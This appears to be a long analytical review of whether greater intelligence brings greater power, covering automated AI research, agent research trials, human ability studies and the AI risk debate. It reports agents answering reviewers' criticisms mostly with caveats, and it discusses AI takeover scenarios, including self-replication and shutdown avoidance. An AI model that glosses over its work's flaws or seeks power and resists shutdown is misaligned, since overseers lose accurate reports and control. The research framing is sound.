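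Another check is the share of a developer's research spending that goes to running AI researchers. An older study of the tradeoff between training and running models implies that a one-point gain is worth roughly as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies. By Cunningham and colleagues' formula, the share would then have to be somewhere between half and all before the loop could sustain itself. No company publishes this share. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months, but it has not said from what level.

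An average since early 2025 can also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is rising, and don't rule out that it will soon pass the threshold. Even then, the acceleration could be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process infinitely efficient would only halve the computing power needed for training. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other process.

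Cunningham and colleagues find it hardest to measure how much research effort rises with capability. They write that this term depends on "the returns to intelligence", which are poorly understood. Their model needs those returns as an input, so it can't settle the dispute over them.

### Can agents answer an open research question?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research projects based on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for model use, further credits for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

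The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas close to the human researchers', then abandoned them after tests on small hand-picked or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They had AI reviewers check their drafts dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems the humans later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

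Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach after months on the same question. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, had also argued publicly that more capable AI need not become more powerful. Still, the failures seem too basic for bias to explain. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's length limit. The result is also compatible with Anthropic's finding that Claude often makes better research decisions than people do, because picking a good next step is different from noticing, four days in, that the whole approach is wrong.

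If AI can do the engineering but not this kind of judgement, the people who provide the judgement become the bottleneck. Tadepalli's limit on what extra copies can achieve would then apply, but in that model the limit rises over time because the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as the technology improves. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer AI models on more papers, which could show how fast that share is shrinking.

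### Would better AI researchers become better strategists?

Even if the loop becomes self-sustaining, AI systems might get extremely good at improving AI without getting much better at negotiating, running companies or planning wars. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into research. If each gain in efficiency adds less to broad capabilities than the last, AI research can accelerate without broad capabilities accelerating too.

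The post *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* gives a reason to expect this. Most skills require practice, and AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. An algorithm that learns more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples. Simulations don't help much either, because an automated researcher that doesn't yet understand diplomacy can't tell whether a simulated diplomat has done well. AI research is unusual because an agent can change some code, run it and soon see whether the result is better.

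Cunningham and colleagues reply that narrow progress could lead to broader progress. An AI system trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while people use them. A system using those algorithms could learn to negotiate by taking part in negotiations, without a ready-made dataset, and its developer could copy what it learned to every other instance. This is a good answer to the claim that the data don't exist, but it makes progress depend on deployment. According to *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the obstacles to deployment don't disappear when model development speeds up. A system that has to learn from real mergers or treaties can learn only as fast as people let it take part in them, and some of the results take years to arrive.

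The little evidence available is mixed. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.4 on general tests but barely outperformed it in the card-game tournament, as the objection predicts. However, skill at those games did seem to carry over to a simulated market and negotiation.

An AI system might also gain power without becoming a good general strategist. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Hacking is close to the work AI research already automates, because hackers mostly write code and quickly find out whether it works. A system that was superhuman only at software could therefore bring its owner large strategic returns, at least until the owner's rivals secured their computers.

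## Do the ablest people achieve far more than the merely able?

In science and mathematics, exceptionally able people achieve far more on average than merely able ones, and the studies that measured people's ability before their achievements found no level beyond which more ability stops helping. Leaders in business and politics are brighter than average but rarely exceptional, and studies conflict on whether ability still rises with pay among the highest earners. Chollet relies on this kind of evidence, as do Barak and Edelman, in pointing out that the cleverest people don't run the world.

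### How modest differences produce huge ones

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists who publish n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 who publish one paper, about 25 publish two and one publishes ten. If nobody published more than 100 papers, the 6 per cent of scientists with at least ten would write 45 per cent of all papers. Most articles also get few citations while a small number get many, according to The Incidental Economist, a health research blog.

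It is tempting to conclude that the most productive scientists must be far more intelligent than the rest. The physicist William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later promoted eugenics, had another explanation. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others, although people differ much less in how fast they run a mile or talk. He proposed that output is the product of several factors:

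output = F₁ × F₂ × … × F₈

The eight factors in his example are finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, writing well, learning from criticism, submitting the paper and persisting with revisions. Someone who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at each of these produces about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

Zener (1968) made the idea more precise by assuming that each factor is independent and equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum. Nobody can then be more than twice as good as the average person on any factor. But with eight factors, the top tenth of researchers would still produce about 71 per cent of all output.

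So a heavy tail can arise without extreme differences in intelligence, but under the same model the returns to intelligence could still be enormous. A researcher whose greater intelligence makes her 50 per cent better at one of the eight steps produces 50 per cent more, while one who is 50 per cent better at all eight produces about 26 times as much. The elasticity depends on how many steps intelligence improves, which we can't tell from publication counts.

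The exact shape of the tail doesn't settle the matter either. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley link each of four types of distribution to a different cause. They attribute the log-normal type, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, to people whose output grows in proportion to what they already have. But multiplying many independent factors also gives a roughly log-normal distribution, without any such growth. It can also be hard to tell which type a dataset belongs to, and *Leaky Pipelines* points out that some supposed power laws fit a log-normal curve better.

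### Luck and early success

Cumulative advantage is the tendency of success to bring more success, as when a famous paper makes it easier for a scientist to get grants. The blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which simulated agents go through repeated trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. When this effect is strong, the most successful agents are less skilled on average than those who did fairly well. Luck helps very skilled agents little because they would have won most trials anyway, and there are so many moderately skilled agents that the lucky ones outnumber the very skilled at the top.

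Sinatra and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, looked at when scientists with long careers published their most-cited paper. It was equally likely to be any paper in a scientist's sequence of publications. For a scientist who writes 50 papers, the chance that the best one is among the first ten is therefore 20 per cent. If early success made later work better, the best papers should tend to come late.

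In their model, a paper's citations are a random draw multiplied by a number Q, which differs between scientists but stays nearly constant over a career. Which paper becomes the hit is a matter of luck, but scientists with a higher Q tend to have bigger hits. Writing more papers also helps. If two scientists have the same Q, the one who writes twice as many papers has a two-thirds chance of producing the pair's most cited paper, which is also the chance that a Hex program with twice its opponent's compute wins.

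Sinatra and colleagues calculated Q from citations rather than from a test of ability, so a stable Q need not reflect talent. A scientist who joins a famous laboratory at 25 and stays there could have a high and stable Q because of the laboratory.

### Measuring ability first

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing people while they are young and recording what they achieve later. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971, gave children under 13 a university entrance test designed for 17-year-olds. The test was hard enough to distinguish children who would all have got top marks at school. Decades later, among the ablest 1 per cent, those in the top quarter had earned more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter. Kell, Lubinski and Benbow reported in 2013 that 44 per cent of 320 participants who had scored in the top 1 in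 10,000 held a doctorate by age 38, compared with about 2 per cent of Americans.

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. The Olympiad is a contest for school pupils with six problems worth seven points each. The average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11. Each additional point was associated with 2.6 per cent more mematical publications and 4.3 per cent more citations, so a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about a third more publications and 59 per cent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success best.

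The table shows three other achievements. The last column multiplies the gain per point by 11 and compares the result with the average contestant's chance. This comparison is approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Achievement | Share of contestants | Gain per point (percentage points) | Relative gain from 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | 1 | 50% |
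| Invited talk at the main world congress | 1% | 0.1 | 110% |
| Fields medal | 0.2% | 0.03 | 165% |

The rarer the achievement, the more ability seems to matter. Gold medallists who went on to a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields medal, the subject's most famous prize, as graduates of the ten leading doctoral programmes. That ratio rests on very few people, since only about nine contestants (0.2 per cent) won the medal.

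This pattern doesn't prove that returns to ability increase. Suppose achievement follows a bell curve and extra ability moves the whole curve up by half a standard deviation. The share of people who pass a threshold one standard deviation above the old average roughly doubles, from 16 to 31 per cent. The share who pass a threshold at three standard deviations rises almost fivefold, from 0.13 to 0.62 per cent. The same gain in ability is therefore worth more when only the very best performance wins, as in many struggles for power.

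High scores might also cause later success by creating opportunities. Agarwal and Gaule's *Online Appendix* (2020) compares contestants who narrowly won a medal with those who narrowly missed one, which can show whether the medal itself helps but can't test the effect of the score.

Circumstances mattered a lot even in this group. Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. By either measure, the gap was as large as the one between contestants whose scores differed by about 13 points. This supports Chollet's claim that the environment holds people back, though Agarwal and Gaule can't rule out that contestants from poor countries trained harder for the contest or preferred better-paid careers.

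Invention shows a similar pattern. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) cites a Finnish study by Aghion and colleagues in which about 7 per cent of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median.

### What a field loses when it loses its stars

Sudden losses of leading scientists can show how much others depended on them. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay and colleagues, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and didn't recover. In a later paper on more deaths, Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders then published more in the dead scientists' fields, and that these papers were especially likely to be highly cited. The stars had apparently helped their collaborators but discouraged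 outsiders from entering their fields.

The economist Fabian Waldinger studied what happened after the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Doctoral students in mathematics did worse if their department had lost excellent professors, but he found no fall in professors' own output when colleagues in their department were dismissed. He later found that a department's output fell about four times as much after losing a tenth of its scientists as after losing a tenth of its buildings to wartime bombing, and the damage from losing scientists lasted for decades.

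These studies measure what a star contributes to other people's work or to a department, not what the star's intelligence contributes. A leading scientist also brings grants, contacts and editorial influence, and her collaborators lose all of these at once when she dies. The results still bear on the dispute because they show that the person at the top of a field can hold assets, such as control over who enters it, that disappear with her.

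### Chief executives and politicians

The best evidence on ability and power comes from Sweden, where the military tested nearly all men at about 18 for several decades. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, uses the records of 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran companies between 2004 and 2010. The records include each man's cognitive test results, his height, and a psychologist's rating of traits such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

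The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, but in the top 0.1 per cent for income. The psychologist's rating predicted who became a chief executive better than the cognitive test did. On all three traits combined, the median large-company chief executive was in the top 5 per cent. For every large-company chief executive, there were more than 100 men in managerial jobs who had a better combination of traits than that median but never ran a large company during those years. The traits explained only about a tenth of what large-company chief executives earned above the norm.

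The same study also gives some support to the idea that intelligence brings power. About 17 per cent of large-company chief executives came from the top 4 per cent in cognitive ability. A man in that group was therefore about five times as likely to run a large company as a man outside it, though still very unlikely to do so because there are so few of these jobs. Pay and company size also rose with the traits in a nearly straight line, with no sign of levelling off.

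Dal Bó and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, found that Swedish politicians scored higher than the people they represented on both the cognitive test and the leadership rating. They also scored higher than their own brothers, so family background doesn't explain the difference. This shows that parties and voters favour able candidates, but not how much more an able politician achieves in office, which is the return that matters here.

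Some very able people may also not want power. Science Norway's report on the study of chief executives suggests that many such people think the money isn't worth the pressure and uncertainty. An AI system built to pursue power wouldn't share that reluctance, so the low number of geniuses among chief executives may understate what a determined genius could do.

### Does ability level off among top earners?

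*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their average wages over 11 years around the age of 40. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. Random error is unlikely to have hidden a steep rise, because the top 1 per cent contained about 590 men, enough to estimate their average ability to within roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

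The same pattern appeared for prestige, but it was weaker. According to Linköping University's summary (2023), cognitive ability was unrelated to differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament.

Sceptics can easily read too much into this plateau, because Keuschnigg and colleagues measured the ability of people who had succeeded, whereas returns to intelligence concern how successful people of a given ability become. A hypothetical country might have 10 geniuses, each with a 50 per cent chance of reaching the top, and 1,000 merely able people, each with a 2 per cent chance. On average, 5 geniuses and 20 able people would get there. Four-fifths of the people at the top would be merely able, even though each genius was 25 times as likely to succeed. Keuschnigg and colleagues predicted the plateau from theories of family advantage and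 cumulative advantage, according to which moderately able people reach the top in large numbers, as they do in this example.

The plateau may also be specific to the Swedish data. Terviö repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts, using the same age range, and found no plateau. The two countries' curves looked very similar for the bottom 90 per cent of earners, but in Finland the curve became steeper at the top, where 29 per cent of the highest-earning 1 per cent had the best possible test score. When Terviö instead looked at average earnings by level of ability, they rose over the whole range, and fastest near the top. His paper is a preliminary draft, and he calls the difference between the countries a mystery.

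One possible cause is that wages are a poor measure of top incomes. Bastani and Waldenström (2021) found that high-ability owners of Swedish companies reclassify labour income as capital income to get a lower tax rate. Some of the ablest top earners would then be missing from the top of the wage data. But in Finland, where owners have a similar incentive, Terviö got nearly the same curve when he left out income from self-employment, so the explanation remains unproven.

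Capital income is still worth examining because it is the closest thing in these data to reinvestment. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, found that men who scored one standard deviation higher in cognitive ability had about 20 per cent more labour income and about 60 per cent more capital income. Between brothers, the difference between these two premiums was smaller, but the premium for capital income was still more than twice that for labour income. More able men also earned higher returns on what they owned. On listed shares, each extra standard deviation of ability went with a return 0.83 percentage points higher a year, compared with an average return of 15.3 per cent.

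If two investors started with the same sum and kept that difference in returns for 30 years, the abler one would end up with about 24 per cent more. The advantage compounds but is small. The share figures cover only 2005 to 2007, and the comparison doesn't adjust for risk, so abler men may simply have bought riskier shares.

### Why ability can look unimportant at the top

Range restriction weakens correlations with ability in any group whose members are similar in ability. Suppose ability and success have a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population. Among the ablest 5 per cent, who differ much less from each other in ability, the correlation falls to about 0.21. An extra unit of ability still brings as much success as it does in the whole population, but ability explains less of the difference in success between people, because luck and other traits vary as much as ever.

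Selection on several traits can completely hide the effect of intelligence. If a board hires anyone whose intelligence and social skill add up to at least three standard deviations above the mean, a candidate with average social skill needs exceptional intelligence, while a more socially skilled candidate can get by with less. Among the people it hires, the most intelligent will tend to have the least social skill. A researcher who looked only at them might conclude that intelligence doesn't help, even though it helped all of them get the job.

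Tests also have ceilings. The Swedish cognitive test is scored from 1 to 9, and in the sample used by Keuschnigg and colleagues the mean was 5.45 and the standard deviation 1.98, according to the blog post *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals of* (2023). The best possible score was only 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the test can't distinguish someone in the top 4 per cent from someone in the top 0.01 per cent. Nor could it have recorded the extremely high scores that Barak and Edelman would expect of leaders if fast information-processing were the key. But the other side can't use the ceiling to explain chief executives' average score, which is less than 1 standard deviation above the mean and well below the ceiling.

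### Beyond the human range

Supporters of the diminishing view can fairly say that cognitive ability explains little of who holds power. If a lead of two or three standard deviations in ability were decisive in business or politics, brilliant people would hold far more of the top positions than they do. Supporters of the compounding view can answer that achievement keeps rising with ability within the top 1 per cent, wherever the tests are hard enough to measure differences in that group.

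Neither side can extend its curve far beyond the data. The highest possible Olympiad score is 2.4 standard deviations above the contestants' average. If every standard deviation kept adding 59 per cent more citations, someone ten standard deviations above average would get about 100 times as many. But a curve that goes flat just beyond the best contestants would fit the same data equally well. Standard deviations also describe a person's rank among other people, so it isn't clear what ten of them would mean for an AI system. (Comparisons between species cover a much wider gap, but raise problems of their own.)

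Exceptional people also have many equals. If ability follows a bell curve, about 250,000 people alive today are at least four standard deviations above the mean. Anyone that brilliant who seeks power will face rivals who are equally brilliant or have advisers who are. The rarity of genius dictators is therefore weak evidence about what an agent could do if nobody else came close to its ability. It is better evidence about a world in which several companies or governments have AI systems of similar strength.

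An AI system could also differ from a human genius in ways that have little to do with intelligence. A brilliant scientist usually has ordinary persistence, needs as much sleep as everyone else and can work in only one place at a time. AI developers can try to raise all eight factors in Shockley's model together and then run many copies of the result. The human data could therefore understate how much such a system would achieve, even if they correctly measured the returns to intelligence alone.

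## Why does each side discount the other's evidence?

Much of the evidence in this dispute is almost equally likely under either view, so people are often right to change their minds very little. But people on both sides also explain away evidence that should count against their views, usually by adding an assumption to account for an awkward result. Simple arithmetic helps to tell which of the two is happening.

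### How far should one observation move someone?

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one view over a rival. It is the probability of the observation if the view is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying someone's odds on the view by this ratio gives the odds they should hold after the observation.

Suppose an observation has an 80 per cent chance of occurring if the compounding view is right and a 70 per cent chance if the diminishing view is right. The likelihood ratio is 8/7, or about 1.14. Someone who thought the views equally likely should now give the compounding view 53 per cent, and a sceptic who gave it 10 per cent should give it 11. Moving that sceptic to 90 per cent would take 33 independent observations of this kind. If the observation doesn't occur, the ratio is 20/30 and the undecided person should drop to 40 per cent.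 A failed prediction is therefore more informative than a successful one in this example.

People who have seen the same evidence can also disagree because they started from different probabilities. The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people with identical starting probabilities must agree once their current estimates are common knowledge. But *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that assuming identical starting probabilities is doubtful in practice.

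It is also often unclear how probable a view makes an observation. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in a project that tests rival theories of consciousness against each other. If an experiment isn't aimed directly at a theory, the theory's supporters may need extra assumptions to derive a prediction, and they then have little confidence in that prediction.

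Suppose the observation that the cleverest people hold little power has a 90 per cent chance if returns to intelligence diminish, a 30 per cent chance if returns compound and humans differ enough for that to matter, and an 85 per cent chance if returns compound but humans differ too little. A believer in compounding who is certain that humans differ too little barely has to change her mind. But if she would have given that assumption only 60 per cent beforehand, the observation had a 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 30 = 63 per cent chance if returns compound. If she started from even odds, her confidence in compounding should fall to 41 per cent. She can legitimately add the assumption, but she can't treat it as certain just because it protects her view from the evidence.

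In practice, nobody can check what someone would have predicted before seeing the evidence, because everyone in this dispute formed their views already knowing that humans dominate apes and that geniuses don't run the world.

### Humans and other apes

People on the compounding side often cite the fact that humans control the planet and chimpanzees don't as proof of what a gap in intelligence can do. In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky writes that from a chimpanzee's perspective, humans do have almost supernatural power over their environment. He compares this with showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517, who wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house because they didn't know how temperature depends on pressure. A much more capable agent might likewise win by methods its opponents wouldn't recognise as ways to win.

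However, people in 1517 had the same brains as people today, so the example shows the power of accumulated knowledge. Chollet makes much the same point about a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would have grown up without writing, in a language of fewer than 5,000 words. The late start of farming also supports him. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old and farming about 12,000, so about 96 per cent of human history had passed before farming began.

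Yudkowsky answers that chimpanzees live in an environment too, yet humans became much smarter than them. Chollet also cites children who grow up without human contact and never learn to speak properly. Yudkowsky replies that the visual part of the brain also develops poorly without visual input in childhood, though much of its design is probably genetic. On whether many minds can outdo one, he cites a chess game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. The game is good evidence that the abilities of many minds don't simply add up, but it was one game, and a chess team can play only one move at a time, whereas a million people can each contribute a different invention to a civilisation.

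In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky also uses human evolution to estimate the shape of the returns curve. Homo sapiens did not take ten times as long to evolve from Homo erectus as Homo erectus took to evolve from Australopithecus, so he infers that successive gains in cognition did not need exponentially more evolution. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". His second argument is about brain size. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection favours a larger brain only if its benefits outweigh the extra energy it uses. He concludes that the marginal returns to brain size were rising, because human ancestors' brains grew for millions of years.

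Brains could also have grown because they became easier to sustain, for instance if food became richer. The returns in this argument are surviving offspring, which individuals can gain by outwitting each other even if their species gains no power. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and still died out. A supporter of the compounding view can explain this by saying that our ancestors' brains worked better, while a sceptic can point to their larger groups and better tools.

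The ape comparison is strong evidence that a large enough gap in intelligence can eventually produce a huge gap in power. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence above the best human level, which is where the two sides disagree. Perhaps humans gained their power by becoming intelligent enough to pass on what they learned, and intelligence beyond that threshold adds little. Humans would dominate apes in that case too. But the long delay before humans began farming is weak evidence that AI would also gain power slowly, because an AI system can start with the knowledge that humans took 300,000 years to accumulate.

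### Clever people without power

Yudkowsky replies to Chollet's argument about high-IQ people that all humans are nearly identical compared with the range of possible minds. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes working together, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in 1,000 (1 in 2¹⁰) would have all ten, and their children would usually lose the combination, so evolution can hardly select for it. Complex abilities therefore have to spread through the whole species, and Einstein had the same mental machinery as everyone else, perhaps slightly better tuned. Similarly, the fact that the smartest chimpanzee can't build a rocket doesn't show that no human could reach the Moon.

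He can also easily imagine a world where the mathematician John von Neumann achieved no more than he did in ours, but a mind a hundred times the size of von Neumann's could do extraordinary things. So he thinks the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The genetic argument makes it unlikely that any human has an entirely new faculty. It doesn't show that differences in how shared faculties are tuned have small effects, and some researchers publish fifty times as fast as their colleagues. Anyone who dismisses the failure of geniuses to take power because the range of human intelligence is too narrow must also dismiss the finding that Olympiad scores predict Fields medals. Sceptics, likewise, can't consistently cite the modest test scores of Swedish chief executives while ignoring the evidence about mathematicians.

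More and less intelligent people live in the same culture, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of intelligence, but only over a narrow range. Humans and apes differ much more in intelligence, but they also differ in language, culture and population size. Anyone estimating the effect of intelligence far above the human range has to extrapolate from one of these flawed comparisons.

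### Games and growth

Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything humans had learned about the game. He sees no strong reason why a general AI system couldn't overtake human science in a similar way. One good reason for doubt is that science has nothing like Go's unlimited practice games. When sceptics cite a program that stopped improving, the other side usually replies that the game had no room left for better play. Researchers have checked this explanation and found that it was correct for Hex and Connect Four but not for one-second Stockfish.

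Both men explain away the economic or scientific trends that don't suit them. Chollet argues that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as in the previous half-century, although the whole civilisation had better tools. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science, but blames bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to hold back a single unified agent. Yet he relies on the growth of world output to refute Chollet's claim of linear progress. His assumption about bureaucracy may be right, but he offers no evidence for it in his reply.

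### Which trend should we extrapolate?

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this at length on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Hanson preferred to start from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and his main example was the history of economic growth. He expects AI to speed up growth enormously, but his 1998 model, in which computers can run emulations of human brains as skilled workers, has no agent smarter than a human. He also saw little reason to expect one project to outgrow everyone else.

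Yudkowsky thinks such trends are a poor guide if the process that produced them changes. His example is the 1942 nuclear pile, where the physicist Enrico Fermi had a control rod pulled out in stages. The neutron level rose and then flattened after every pull except the last, when it kept climbing, as Fermi had predicted. Someone who had only seen the earlier readings would have expected it to flatten again.

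The example also partly supports Hanson. Fermi could predict the change because he understood neutrons well enough to calculate that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands intelligence nearly as well. Without a tested theory, people must choose between relying on a trend that may break and an argument that may be wrong. Those who trust these to different degrees will interpret the same data differently.

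### Eight weeks of structured argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project.

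Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They debated online and in about 35 moderated video calls. With the organisers, they came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

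Half the participants moved towards the other side, but the two groups remained far apart. The median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among the sceptics and fell from 25 to 20 per cent among the concerned. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and six concerned participants lowered theirs. Three of those six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI, not to the sceptics' arguments.

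Both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* could summarise most of the other's arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why each discounts the other's evidence. A reader of the paper noticed that the sceptics' summary left out one of the concerned group's arguments, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics thought that many things had to go wrong for humanity to die out. Each group treated its own expected outcome as the default and asked the other to justify every step away from it.

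The table shows how some possible events by 2030 would change the forecasts. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Each figure is a separate median, so individual forecasts can change more than a row shows.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if it happens / doesn't | Sceptics: chance of event | Risk if it happens / doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
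| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least a 5% chance | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
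| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Faster economic growth would not have changed either group's median forecast. The METR question was the best at bringing the groups together, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected it to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

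It can be rational to expect one's forecast to change little. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 per cent chance can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of ever raising that to 1 per cent. The METR finding would multiply the median sceptic's odds by about ten. Two independent findings of that strength would raise the forecast to about 9 per cent, and three would raise it to 50 per cent, so evidence could change the sceptics' minds, but they didn't expect to see it.

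None of the cruxes measured how much power extra intelligence brings, but another result suggests that the groups disagree about this. Both thought it very likely (medians of 90 and 88 per cent) that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive domains. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected AI to surpass humans in cognitive ability long before it surpassed them in power. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities or that many tasks would still require people, but the institute calls its explanation of this delay preliminary.

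The participants were few, and the organisers had picked them because they disagreed. Still, small changes of mind are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34 per cent reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave more complicated answers.

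### Did better forecasters turn out to be more worried?

The study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Most of its questions don't resolve until 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 questions from the larger 2022 tournament that preceded it. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reports that both superforecasters and domain experts underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance to the gold-level result that AI achieved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent, so the result favours the experts' forecasts by a likelihood ratio of 3.7.

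It is much weaker evidence about who is right on risk. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how worried a forecaster was. A sceptic can also accept that AI improved faster than expected and still doubt that capability brings much power. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not simply assuming that everything changes slowly.

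### Agreement about the next few years

In November 2025, two groups with very different expectations published a joint statement in Asterisk Magazine, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. "AI as Normal Technology" is the Knight Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power need not grow with capability. Some of the statement's authors had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

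Both sides thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, perhaps even ARC-AGI-3. They also agreed that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. So neither GPT-6 Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3 nor a failed flight booking should change either side's view much.

The two sides disagree about what a benchmark score means. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system can do extremely well on a programming benchmark and still be unable to replace programmers. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but considers it smaller, and treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence that AI will soon automate AI research.

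Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if "strong AGI" is in use within a decade. Strong AGI here means AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. A test that late can't guide decisions in the meantime. The *AI 2027* team gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, but the statement doesn't specify what would make them abandon their view. The two groups said they were working on measures that could distinguish their predictions earlier.

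### When is discounting reasonable?

Each side can test whether it is discounting evidence fairly by imagining the opposite result. If the cleverest one person in 10,000 usually ended up running the country, supporters of the compounding view would surely cite that, so they can call the actual record weak evidence against them, but not irrelevant. Likewise, if humans had large brains and still lived as a marginal species, sceptics would say that intelligence brings little power, so human dominance over other apes should count at least slightly against them.

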